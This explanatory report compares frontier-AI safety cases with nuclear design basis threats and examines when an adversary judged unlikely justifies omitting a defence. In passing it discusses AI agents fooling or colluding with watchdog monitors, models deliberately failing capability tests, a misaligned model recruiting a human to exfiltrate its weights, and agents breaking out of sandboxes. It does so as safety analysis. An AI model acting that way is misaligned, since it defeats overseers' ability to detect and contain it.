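# How safety cases justify omitting defences against adversary behaviour assumed unlikely

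## Safety cases, adversaries and the defences they leave out

In a safety case, the developer of a system sets out step by step, with evidence, why the system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and it has since spread to aircraft, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Typically, a developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a system. An independent party then reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been trying to adapt the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

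Every safety case leaves out some possible defences. Some of these would have worked against adversaries, meaning people, groups or AI models whose own choices could cause the harm, as opposed to accidents or faults. Developers often omit such a defence because they judge that the adversary is unlikely to try. An exclusion is a statement, explicit or implied, that a safety case does not defend against a given adversary or action. Nuclear regulators make exclusions deliberately by writing a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports that rely partly on how its models tend to behave. In both fields, it is hard to say when a judgement about what an adversary will attempt can replace a defence.

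### The parts of a safety case

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. This section uses five parts, separating assumptions from scope because most exclusions are found there. The claim is the safety objective that the system is said to meet. The argument explains why the evidence is relevant and sufficient. The evidence includes test results and expert reports. Assumptions are conditions that the developer takes as given, and the context is who can use the system, how and for how long.

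Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a chatbot, purely as an illustration. Boiled down to three lines, it runs roughly as follows.

- Claim: with the model open to anyone who has a free online account (the context), the chance that it causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million a year.
- Argument: the model lacks the abilities that causing such an event would take, assuming that better prompting and further training add no more than a set margin.
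- Evidence: an expert report on which abilities those are, test results for each of them, and a report from outside testers who tried to get harm out of the model.

The case would not cover a thief who copied this model and trained it well past the margin. Nobody reading the three lines could tell whether the developer had considered this possibility and dismissed it or had never considered it. This matters because, according to Buhl and colleagues, a system should be assumed unsafe until convincing arguments show otherwise. It seems right to hold exclusions to the same rule.

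Limits on a safety claim are normal, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a category for claims that safety holds only within defined operating boundaries. But an assumption that nobody will attempt something is an odd boundary, because the developer cannot enforce it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of deployment assumptions: that a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are secure from human actors, and that companies with permission to retrain the model will follow the terms of service. A developer can support the first with security measures and test them, but the second is a prediction of what other people will choose to do.

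### Why an adversary is not a fault

Safety engineering developed mainly to deal with faults, and its standard defence against them is redundancy. Clymer and colleagues use the example of a brake cable that snaps too rarely to fail in testing, but often enough that some cable will snap once many cars are on the road. Designers respond by fitting independent brakes. If each of four brakes failed independently on one journey in a thousand, all four would fail together on one journey in a trillion.

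Multiplying failure probabilities assumes that the failures are independent, and an adversary can make them coincide. Suppose a developer sets several AI models (watchdogs) to check the work of another (the agent). The watchdogs' random lapses will seldom coincide, but the agent might find one strategy that fools them all, or they might cooperate with it. Adding watchdogs would then reduce the risk much less than the multiplication suggests.

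In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) treat mistakes separately because they involve no adversary. They expect ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, to reduce the risk from mistakes drastically. Testing proves less when there is an adversary, because a bad actor may put far more effort into misusing a model than the developer did when it tried and failed. To compensate, they propose handicapping the defence, for example by giving testers full knowledge of the safeguards or loosening the safeguards while the testers attack.

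Adversaries also learn. Clymer and colleagues consider a developer that shuts everything down the moment it catches an AI system attempting a catastrophe. If attempts are independent, and each has probability *s* of succeeding and *c* of being detected, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches one is *s*/(*s* + *c*). With *s* at 1% and *c* at 9%, that is one in ten. Real attempts would not be independent, because a system that fails unnoticed may learn about the defences and do better next time. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest allowing the system a generous number of practice attempts before measuring its chance of success.

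Another difference, perhaps the most important for exclusions, is that leaving out a defence can make an attack more likely, whereas leaving out a spare cable doesn't make the main one more likely to snap. A burglar who discovers that a house has no alarm at the back may well go round to the back. So an estimate of how likely an attempt is, made while a defence was in place, can become wrong once the defence is removed.

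### Intent, capability and opportunity

An attack can succeed only if someone is willing to try it (intent), is able to carry it out (capability) and has the access to do so (opportunity). If any one of these is missing, the attack fails or never starts, so a safety case only has to show that one is missing. It makes sense to choose the one whose absence is best supported by evidence.

Clymer and colleagues illustrate this, without these labels, with a story about a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk, or is in jail, or is so committed to the law that he would not take it. Some of these reassurances are much easier to check than others. Testers can set a model a task and see whether it fails, and an inspector can check whether a computer is connected to the internet. But an assessor has to infer intent from past conduct and likely motives,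 and intent can change after the assessment.

During training, OpenAI relies mostly on limiting a model's opportunity to cause harm, and it relies more on the model's intent as release approaches. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company depends more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain that a model behaves as its developers intend. (A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a model under test away from outside systems.) As models gain broader access, their alignment matters more.

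Barriers can also fail. OpenAI had relied on sandboxing to contain its models, but in July 2026 its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since cut its training clusters off from the live internet and now monitors frontier models in most of the settings where it runs them.

A safety case must also specify whose intent is in question. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for their own ends. Misalignment is an AI model acting on aims or methods that its developer did not intend. Shah and colleagues treat the user as the adversary in misuse and the AI itself as the adversary in misalignment. They count a model that knowingly causes harm as misaligned even if it doesn't try to hide the harm, so an argument that a model is not secretly plotting would rule out only part of what they call misalignment.

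Good evidence about one of these adversaries does not carry over to the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that even an aligned general AI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. A model that follows instructions faithfully is a better tool for whoever gives them, including someone malicious. The two adversaries can also work together. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned model that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company. A developer could correctly rule out each one acting alone, the person for lacking access and the model for lacking help, and still overlook the threat they pose together.

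### Four kinds of argument, and where intent enters

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could make into four kinds: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. Much of the later work on AI safety cases builds on this scheme. Only trustworthiness arguments are explicitly about intent, but all four kinds include assumptions about it.

In an inability argument, the developer argues that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. A red team (testers who play the attacker) lists strategies that users or the model might follow and designs harmless stand-in tasks that anyone following those strategies would have to manage. The developer then trains the model on these tasks and shows that it still cannot do them. This argument depends indirectly on assumptions about intent, because the red team has to be about as good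 as the real attackers at finding strategies. To argue that it is, the developer must work out who those attackers might be, what resources they have and how motivated they are. A developer who underestimates their motivation will test with too weak a red team. An advanced model might also fail the tasks on purpose. Training it on them guards against this, though perhaps imperfectly.

Control arguments are similar, except that they take into account the restrictions the developer has imposed, and claim that the system cannot cause the harm while these are in place. The developer deliberately assumes that some users and models, though not all, are pursuing their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. In the standard setup, this assumption covers the agent but not the watchdog, so the developer has to justify trusting the watchdog with a trustworthiness argument. The safety case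 still depends on an assumption about intent, but it concerns a different component, ideally one that is easier to vouch for.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer concedes that the system could do the harm but argues that it would not. The evidence is good behaviour across many tests, plus some reason to expect that behaviour to continue after release. But a model might behave well only until it sees a promising chance to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think that ruling this out conservatively for advanced systems will probably take fundamental research advances.

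Deference means accepting the judgement of AI advisers that another system is safe. The advisers must be at least as competent as the humans who would otherwise decide, which people can observe, and they must report their conclusions honestly. The whole argument therefore depends on intent again, this time the advisers' intent.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in roughly this order as systems become more powerful, because inability arguments stop being true. In March 2024 they could write that AI systems seemed utterly incapable of unacceptable outcomes in any environment they might plausibly end up in, a claim that would be hard to make after July 2026. If the predicted order is right, developers will rely increasingly on arguments about intent, which currently need the most research.

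### Four reasons for leaving a defence out

At least four reasons could explain why a developer has no defence against its own engineers stealing a model, and each needs different support.

A safety case may rest on the claim that engineers are unable to steal the model, for instance because no single person can reach the weights. That is a claim about capability or opportunity, and somebody can test it. It may instead rest on the claim that they could steal the model but are unlikely to try, which has to be supported by evidence about vetting, motives and past conduct. With no defence in place, an attempt might well succeed, so this second argument depends almost entirely on an attempt being unlikely.

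A safety case may also omit a defence because it would cost too much for what it would prevent. British safety regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that whoever is responsible for a risk may stop reducing it when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, recommend this test for frontier AI. They observe that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity of the harm look infinite, and they propose the test as a way to deal with that problem. It is not obvious that weighing cost against improvement works well when the possible loss is infinite.

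The remaining possibility is that nobody thought of it.

From here on, this report discusses defences that a developer leaves out because the adversary is unlikely to try the behaviour they guard against. These are easy to confuse with defences that nobody thought of, because a safety case can fail to mention either kind. Once someone points out the gap, a developer can easily say "we considered that unlikely", whether or not anyone did. Clymer and colleagues report a warning from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson that safety arguments often omit important threat models (statements of who might cause harm, by what route, with what means and for what reason) and that reviewers may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern in his review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006.

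Anyone who excludes an adversary from a safety case as unlikely should record that judgement. Safety engineers keep hazard logs, which list the hazards an organisation has to deal with, and they expect a named person to accept whatever risk remains. A similar entry for an excluded adversary could describe the adversary, explain why an attempt is thought unlikely, and name whoever accepted the risk. If there is no such entry, a reviewer does best to assume that nobody considered the matter.

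Finding an adversary that nobody imagined takes outside effort, because keeping a log will not reveal it. Clymer and colleagues propose that third-party experts write a "risk case" against the system, for decision-makers to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases. Shah and colleagues more modestly suggest keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two are less likely to share blind spots.

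### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues have broader complaints about how AI researchers have borrowed the method. Their main one is that AI safety cases mostly defend a release decision by reporting tests on a finished model, whereas in other industries a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. They give the example of aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They also find claims with evidence but no argument connecting the two, such as the claim in one published template that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack.

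They also point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains, despite efforts to join them. An AI safety case that deals with thieves or scheming models therefore applies a method developed for accidents to a security problem. The method's decades of success with aircraft and reactors are weaker evidence for that use than they might seem.

Some of the criticism from Feakins and colleagues is a little harsh. As they acknowledge, Buhl and colleagues do mention safety cases that start before development and change over a system's life. But Feakins and colleagues are right that the foundations are weak. None of the AI safety case work they list, including the papers by Buhl and colleagues and by Clymer and colleagues, had been through formal peer review. The four kinds of argument are best treated as a useful vocabulary.

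Practice has moved somewhat towards what the engineers want. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. During training, a developer may reasonably decide that a model needs no further defence because the sandbox gives it no opportunity to do harm. That reason no longer applies once the model leaves the sandbox, and the developer then has to find another reason or build the defence.

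## How nuclear regulators decide which attackers a plant need not resist

American regulators first wrote down in 1967 that a nuclear plant need not defend itself against certain attackers. Governments have since developed a procedure for making such decisions, which produces a document called a design basis threat. A plant's operator need not plan for anyone the document does not describe. Regulators leave out some attackers because they think them unlikely to attack, and others because no private company could afford to stop them or because stopping them is the army's job. Giving the problem to somebody else is a fifth reason for omitting a defence, in addition to the four in the previous section, and nuclear security relies on it heavily.

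### From known threats to a design basis threat

The usual method comes from *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 2021. The IAEA's advice on nuclear security does not bind governments, so countries adapt the method to their own needs.

A government first collects what its police, intelligence services, armed forces and plant operators know about people who might attack or steal from a nuclear site, and assesses how credible that information is. Officials then describe each adversary under about twenty headings, including motive, persistence, willingness to die, numbers, weapons, vehicles, money, knowledge of the site and possible help from an insider. They should also consider abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, because a security system designed only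 for known threats may not work against later ones.

Officials then screen the list of adversaries. They identify the targets where an attack could have unacceptable radiological consequences, and may drop any adversary that could not carry out such an attack. They may also drop those that could but have neither the motive nor the intention.

Under the IAEA's rule, officials must ignore the fences and guards already in place when they judge an adversary's capability. Otherwise they might exclude an adversary because a fence would stop him, and the operator might then take down the fence because no adversary on the list made it necessary. This is the same mistake as in the previous section's example of the burglar and the missing alarm.

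The IAEA gives a stronger warning about motive, advising caution before officials exclude a highly capable adversary solely because he seems not to want to attack. Officials should check whether his supposed motive fits the consequences of the attack, and whether their information about his motives is reliable enough. A gang that steals for money, for example, has little reason to cause a meltdown but might steal material to sell. Officials should document their reasons for every exclusion and reconsider it if new information undermines those reasons.

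Not knowing what an adversary intends is a reason for more protection. For sites where an attack would do less damage, a government can often prescribe standard security measures without drawing up a design basis threat. But the IAEA suggests drawing one up even for these sites if a highly capable adversary's intentions are unknown or if there is too little information. By that standard, a developer who writes "we have no evidence that anyone intends this" has given a reason to examine the threat more closely.

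After the screening, officials group the surviving adversaries into types. Each type should combine only attributes that could realistically occur together, which rules out an imaginary attacker with the worst features of everyone on the list. Officials then adjust the types for policy. They tend to raise the assumed capabilities to be conservative and lower them when weighing costs against benefits. Finally, they tailor the result to particular sites, consult those affected and issue it.

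The finished document therefore combines a judgement about attackers with a judgement about money. The IAEA asks officials to document their reasons for screening out an adversary, but not their reasons for the policy adjustments. This seems like a mistake, because if officials removed a weapon from the list, a later reviewer needs to know whether they thought nobody would bring it or that defending against it would cost too much.

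The IAEA supplies a model form with one column for armed adversaries and another for unarmed ones. Its rows include sabotage, willingness to kill, and approach by air, road, rail, water or underground. Someone has to enter "yes" or "no" for sabotage, which makes it easier to see when it has been excluded.

The government takes responsibility for attackers too strong for the operator. It sets a level of capability above which it will lead the response, and its contingency plan should cover attackers above that level. (AI developers draw a similar line when they sort potential thieves of model weights into levels.) The operator may still have to help resist the attack or limit the damage. The operator's case for leaving these attackers to the government depends on the quality of the government's plan, which the operator may never see.

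### Attacks by an enemy of the United States

The American exclusion of 1967 arose partly from a dispute about Cuba. Early in 1966, Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who represented himself, objected that Cuba might bomb them. He was concerned about the likelihood of an attack between 1970 and 2011, when the company expected to run the reactors. He conceded that the danger in 1967 was not the issue, as the D.C. Circuit recounted in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968).

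The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors at the time, refused to consider the question. During the case it also made its existing practice a rule, now section 50.13 of the energy title of the Code of Federal Regulations. *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) does not require applicants for a reactor licence to provide design features or other measures specifically to protect against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person".

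The commission gave several reasons, none of which was that an attack was unlikely. It argued that a civilian company could not predict how an enemy would attack or design a reactor to withstand the full range of modern weapons. It also argued that the country traditionally relied on its military for defence against such attacks, and that everyone shared the risk. Much of the relevant information was secret, and the commission did not want to discuss the rest in public hearings. It added that a reactor's massive containment might help in an attack, although that was not its purpose.

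The D.C. Circuit upheld both the licence and the rule. It held that Congress had expected applicants to prove that their plants were secure against the applicants' own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever a foreign enemy might be able to do in 1984. The commission believed that requiring proof against enemy attack for a plant's entire life would "stifle utterly the peaceful utilization of atomic energy". Siegel had argued that the uncertainty of the next forty years was a reason to plan for an attack, but the court considered that uncertainty part of what made the burden unreasonable.

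*Siegel* settled who may decide on the exclusion. It is not evidence that the risk was small, and the judges did not ask whether the armed forces had any particular plan for Turkey Point. The rule also excludes attackers based on who they are, whereas the IAEA bases exclusion on how strong they are. "Other person" is a loose phrase, and it is not obvious from the text when a well-armed criminal gang, which the plant must resist, becomes an enemy that it may ignore.

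### The attackers American plants must resist

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in 1975. Its rules have included design basis threats for sabotage and for theft of nuclear material since 1979, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*.

The threat that the NRC first required plants to defend against did not include a vehicle bomb. In 1989 the NRC asked plants to make contingency plans for one but did not require permanent barriers. In February 1993, an intruder drove a car into the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. He had no bomb, but guards took about four hours to find him. Less than three weeks later, terrorists exploded a vehicle bomb under the World Trade Center in New York.

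Nobody had attacked a nuclear plant with a vehicle bomb when the NRC added a land vehicle bomb to the design basis threat in 1994 and required plants to install barriers. The NRC relied on two events from 1993. An intruder had driven into the Three Mile Island plant, which showed the opportunity, and the World Trade Center bombing had shown the intent. Combining this evidence was sensible, because waiting for one adversary to show both would have meant waiting for an attack.

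The next revision followed the hijackings of September 2001. On 29 April 2003 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered existing plants to prepare for a stronger threat. Its *Design Basis Threat* (2005) proposed turning those orders into a general rule, and the final version, *Design Basis Threat* (2007), appeared in March 2007.

An older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations described an external assault by "several persons". The current edition's *Purpose and scope* describes attackers who can operate as one group or several, through one entry point or many. They have military training, know what to target, are willing to kill or be killed, and may have active help from an insider. Plants must also prepare for an insider acting alone, bombs in land vehicles or boats, and cyber attack. The public text omits the number of attackers because such details would help an attacker. Outsiders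 can therefore see which kinds of attack the rule covers but cannot judge whether the assumed force is large enough.

The text does not mention attack from the air, although regulators already knew it was possible. Deinken recounts in *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear Power* that in November 1972 three hijackers threatened to crash an airliner into the nuclear complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Atomic Energy Commission maintained that a crash might have released only a little radiation, but the plant was still ordered to suspend operations.

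In 2007 the NRC argued that the military and aviation security agencies were responsible for active defence against aircraft, while plants should concentrate on limiting the damage after an impact. It could hardly have argued that nobody would attempt such an attack. It had already ordered plants to prepare for large fires and explosions. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld this division of responsibility in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). In the same year the NRC required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large airliner strike.

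This exclusion is better constructed than the one from 1967 because the operator, though not required to stop the aircraft, must still prepare for the possibility that no one else will.

### Whether the industry's costs shaped the list

In March 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Nuclear Power Plants*, a broadly favourable report on how the NRC had drawn up the 2003 threat. Trained threat analysts had recommended changes based on what terrorists had shown they could do, and the number of attackers in the final version generally matched the analysts' recommendation.

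Other elements did not match. The analysts had sought comments from interested parties, including the nuclear industry, which objected to some of the proposed changes, particularly to certain weapons. The NRC's staff then altered some of the recommendations. NRC officials told the GAO that the staff did so because of further analysis of intelligence. The GAO did not establish that this was false, but it complained that the process made it appear that the NRC had based the changes on what the industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against, instead of on the threat.

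It is unclear from the public evidence whether cost shaped the list, since the same weapons would be missing either way. The GAO recommended that a separate office collect the industry's comments, so that the analysts would not have to deal with them while assessing the threat. It also wanted the commissioners to have explicit criteria for approving the final version.

Keeping the estimate of the threat separate from the decision about which defences to pay for matters even if everyone involved was honest. Operators know things that regulators need, including what a defence would cost, and the IAEA recommends asking them. But an analyst who hears that a defence is unaffordable may start to find the corresponding attack less plausible. Separation makes this unintended bias less likely. It would also leave a record of any attack that the NRC considered credible but chose not to defend against,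 which might be uncomfortable to publish.

### Two courts on whether terrorism is too remote

American courts have also disagreed about whether a regulator may decline even to analyse an attack. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to assess the significant environmental effects of a project before they approve it. The NRC had maintained that the Act did not require it to assess the effects of terrorism.

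*San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006) concerned a spent fuel store at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The NRC argued that a terrorist attack was too far removed from the natural or expected consequences of licensing the store, that the risk could not be calculated, that the law did not require a worst-case analysis, and that a public process was the wrong place for sensitive security information. The Ninth Circuit held that none of these arguments justified doing no analysis at all. It found the claim of remoteness hard to reconcile with the government's own efforts to protect nuclear sites against terrorists, and it did not accept that an agency must be able to quantify a risk before considering it.

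The ruling required the NRC to carry out an assessment but left the conclusion to the agency. The NRC did the assessment, concluded that the store would have no significant environmental effect, and won when the case returned to the Ninth Circuit in 2011.

The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, reached the opposite conclusion in *New Jersey v. NRC* (2009). The state wanted the NRC to analyse an aircraft attack before renewing the Oyster Creek plant's licence. The court held that the law covers only effects with a reasonably close causal connection to the agency's decision. It found the connection too remote in this case, because an attack would cause damage only if a criminal acted and every government agency responsible for stopping him failed. The judges also noted that the NRC had already studied sabotage in general terms and concluded that the consequences would be no worse than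 those of a severe accident.

These rulings conflict on the law, and the NRC chose to follow the Ninth Circuit's ruling only within that circuit. They conflict less on risk, because the Third Circuit was mainly deciding whether the NRC's action would count as the legal cause of the damage. An attack can be quite likely without the regulator being its cause, so the Third Circuit's ruling doesn't support a safety case that excludes an attack as improbable.

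The Ninth Circuit's reasoning is more useful to someone reviewing a safety case because it provides a test of consistency. An organisation that pays for guards against an attack cannot easily claim that the attack is too remote to consider. The test can be unfair, since the guards may be why the attack is unlikely. In that case, the organisation should record that it is relying on the guards.

### The rules in 2026

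The exclusion of enemy attack remains in force and now covers newer kinds of licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts* (2007) applies it to another licensing route and to approvals of standard designs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *10 CFR Part 53*, a newer set of rules for advanced reactors, has a section with the same heading. The design basis threat in section 73.1 was also still as described above in July 2026.

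The NRC may change how thoroughly plants have to defend against the attackers on the list. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its reactor security requirements to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". In February 2026 the NRC abandoned three planned rules on security for spent fuel and a waste repository, partly because of that order, as Nuclear News reported in *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026). In June the NRC issued a much larger proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026).

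Reactors would still have to protect against the design basis threat. But the NRC would replace "high assurance" in its security objectives with "reasonable assurance", which it decided in 2016 means the same thing in practice. It would drop the minimum of ten armed responders at each plant and let the operator work out how many it needs. Operators could also rely on the police or other outside forces, but would need the commission's approval to rely on them entirely. Tactical drills would fall from four a year to two. Each plant would still hold at least one full mock attack a year, but each guard would have to take part in one only every three years instead of annually.

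The proposal would also let a plant drop most physical security requirements if its operator showed that the attackers listed in the design basis threat could not cause a release of radiation above a set dose, even with no guards, alarms or human intervention. This resembles the inability arguments that Clymer and colleagues describe for AI. But the operator would have to consider only the attackers on the list. If the list omits air attack, a plant could qualify without showing anything about aircraft, and the earlier decision to leave out air attack would help justify dropping the security requirements.

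Some spent fuel stores away from operating reactors would no longer have to defend against the design basis threat. The NRC's reason is that an attack there would do much less damage, not that an attack is unlikely.

The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also relaxes rules on drug testing and fatigue, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. When the proposal appeared, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that it would let owners dramatically weaken their defences and that its clear objective was to save them money. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the proposal in the agency's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, saying that the existing rules reflected the threats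 and technologies of the past.

The estimate of savings doesn't settle the disagreement, because it leaves out how much more likely an attack would be to succeed under the relaxed rules. The critics are right that a regulator can keep every attacker on the list and still accept more risk from them, so someone who compares only the old and new lists will miss the change.

*NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* (ExecutiveGov, October 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under the president's order, so the proposal had apparently not become final by then. In November the NRC moved to narrow the work of its independent panel of reactor safety experts. According to *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), the notice places threat assessment and physical security outside the panel's reviews, so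 checking the list of attackers would fall to someone else.

### Zaporizhzhia and the limits of leaving it to the state

In March 2022 the Russian army seized Europe's largest nuclear power plant, the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine. Ukraine, like other countries, had left defence against an invading army to its armed forces, which could not hold the area. The fighting started a fire in a training building but caused no release of radiation.

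The operator could not reasonably have been expected to defeat the Russian army. No plant could do that, and the Atomic Energy Commission was right on this point in 1967. The weak point was the assumption that the state would still be able to defend the plant. A plant that relies on the government for defence against enemy attack needs that protection during an invasion, when it is most likely to fail.

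After the attack, the occupiers kept the plant and Ukrainian staff had to go on running it under Russian military control, an outcome that a security plan might not anticipate. The last working reactor stopped generating power in September 2022, but the fuel still needed cooling. The plant repeatedly lost all outside electricity, once for about a month in 2025, and depended on emergency diesel generators. Engineers had provided those generators for ordinary grid failures, but they also proved useful in a war, much as the commission had suggested containment might.

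After the seizure, the IAEA stationed experts at the plant, and its director general, Rafael Grossi, set out principles for protecting nuclear sites in wartime. At the United Nations Security Council in May 2023, he asked both sides not to attack the plant, launch attacks from it, or use it as a base for heavy weapons. These appeals to armies' intentions may well help, but they do not protect a plant from an army that ignores them.

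An operator can limit the consequences of an attack even if it cannot defeat the attackers. It can store extra fuel for the generators, shut reactors down early and arrange relief for exhausted staff. Under the IAEA's guidance, an operator may still have to limit the damage from attackers who are the government's responsibility. Section 50.13 exempts American applicants more broadly, both from resisting an enemy and from taking measures designed specifically to protect against the effects of its attack.

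## Calculating when an unlikely attack justifies no defence

A developer who leaves out a defence because an attack is unlikely has to decide how low the probability must be to justify the omission. That threshold depends on what the defence costs, how often an adversary has a chance to attack, and how much harm the defence would prevent. It is simple to calculate if adversaries behave the same way whatever the developer does, but harder if they respond to the defences. American risk analysts have argued for years about whether anyone should assign probabilities to the actions of adversaries who respond in this way.

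### The omission rule

A developer can justify omitting a defence if

*C* > *N* × *p* × (*s*₀ − *s*₁) × *H*

where *C* is the cost of the defence over some period, *N* is the number of occasions in that period when an adversary could make an attempt, and *p* is the chance of an attempt on each occasion. An attempt causes harm with chance *s*₀ without the defence and *s*₁ with it. *H* is the size of that harm, in the same units as the cost. The right-hand side is therefore the harm that the developer can expect the defence to prevent.

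Suppose a developer runs 10,000 sandboxed tests of AI agents a month and is considering a second network barrier, which would cost $200,000 a month. It estimates that a harmful breakout would cost $50 million, and that the barrier would lower the chance of one by 0.01 for each attempt.

The barrier then prevents $500,000 of expected harm per attempt (0.01 × $50 million), so it pays for itself at 0.4 attempts a month, or about five a year. Over 10,000 runs a month, that is one attempt in 25,000 runs. This is the break-even likelihood, the value of *p* at which the two sides of the rule are equal:

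*p* = *C* / (*N* × (*s*₀ − *s*₁) × *H*)

The main advantage of the break-even likelihood is that the developer can calculate it before anyone has estimated *p*. The developer then only has to show that the chance of an agent trying to break out is below 1 in 25,000, without estimating it exactly. Calling an attempt "unlikely" isn't enough, because an agent that tried once in 10,000 runs would be well behaved by everyday standards, but the second barrier would still be worth two and a half times its cost.

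The break-even likelihood is inversely proportional to the number of runs and to the harm. The following values are for a barrier of the same cost and effectiveness.

| Harm from a successful attempt | 1,000 runs a month | 10,000 runs a month | 100,000 runs a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 1 in 250 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 25,000 |
| $50 million | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| $500 million | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |

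A developer that increases its runs from 10,000 to 100,000 a month has to support a claim ten times as strong to leave out the same barrier, even if the model has not changed. This assumes the barrier costs the same however many runs there are. If it costs $20 per run instead, the number of runs cancels out and the break-even likelihood stays at 1 in 25,000.

The rule's *p* should be the combined probability of an attempt by any adversary the defence would stop. A developer can easily misuse the rule by dividing the threat too finely. Suppose the barrier would be equally effective against five kinds of adversary, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of making an attempt on any run. Each probability is well below break-even, so the developer could write five sound-looking exclusions. But the combined probability is 1 in 20,000, which is high enough that the developer should build the barrier.

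Runs of the same model also tend to go wrong together. An average of 1 in 25,000 might mean a 4% chance that the model tries to break out in 1 of every 1,000 runs and a 96% chance that it never tries. The developer would then face either no attempts or about ten a month. The barrier is worth less than the rule implies if the developer would notice the first attempt and stop testing, and more if several agents breaking out together would do disproportionate damage.

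Break-even is also more lenient than the British standard, which permits omitting a defence only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. If a regulator took that to mean a cost ten times the value of the improvement, the developer could omit the barrier only if *p* were below 1 in 250,000.

### Cost-benefit analysis of counterterrorism

*Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) applies the same arithmetic to US spending on domestic security since the attacks of September 2001. It uses four variables: the likelihood of a successful attack, the losses it would cause, how much a security measure reduces the risk, and the cost of the measure. The likelihood of a successful attack corresponds to *N* × *p* × *s*₀, and the reduction in risk to (*s*₀ − *s*₁)/*s*₀. Multiplying these two by the losses gives the right-hand side of the omission rule.

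Mueller and Stewart then ask how many attacks homeland security spending would have to avert to be justified. They put the increase in spending at $75 billion a year, which they call very conservative because it leaves out costs such as time spent in airport security lines. According to the Independent Institute, an American think tank, they calculated that the spending would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year on the scale of the failed Times Square bombing of 2010, even under charitable assumptions about how well the measures work.

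The break-even figure of 1,667 attacks a year depends heavily on the size of the attack. Dividing $75 billion by 1,667 gives a benefit of about $45 million per attack. If each attack were a thousand times as costly, the same spending would break even at fewer than two a year. Mueller and Stewart consider a range of losses, and anyone who uses their method should do the same.

In an article for Slate, Mueller and Stewart also argue that terrorism is measurable, because there is plenty of data on how often terrorists attack and how much damage they do, and insurers have a financial reason to understand it. This argument is good for ordinary bombings, but weaker for rare catastrophes and weaker still for a new AI model, which has no record outside its developer's own tests.

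### Why the likelihood changes when the defences do

A fixed *p* is reasonable for a lightning strike, but an attacker with a choice of routes will respond to whatever the developer defends.

Suppose attackers can use route A, which succeeds with chance 0.5, or route B, which succeeds with chance 0.2. They have been using A. A planner who goes by past attempts, with a small allowance for surprises, gives the next attack a 95% chance of using A and a 5% chance of using B. The planner then pays for a defence that cuts the chance of success on A to 0.1. If the likelihoods stayed fixed, the expected loss from each attack would now be

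0.95 × 0.1*H* + 0.05 × 0.2*H* = 0.105*H*

But attackers who know the odds will switch to B. The true figure is 0.2*H*, nearly twice the planner's estimate.

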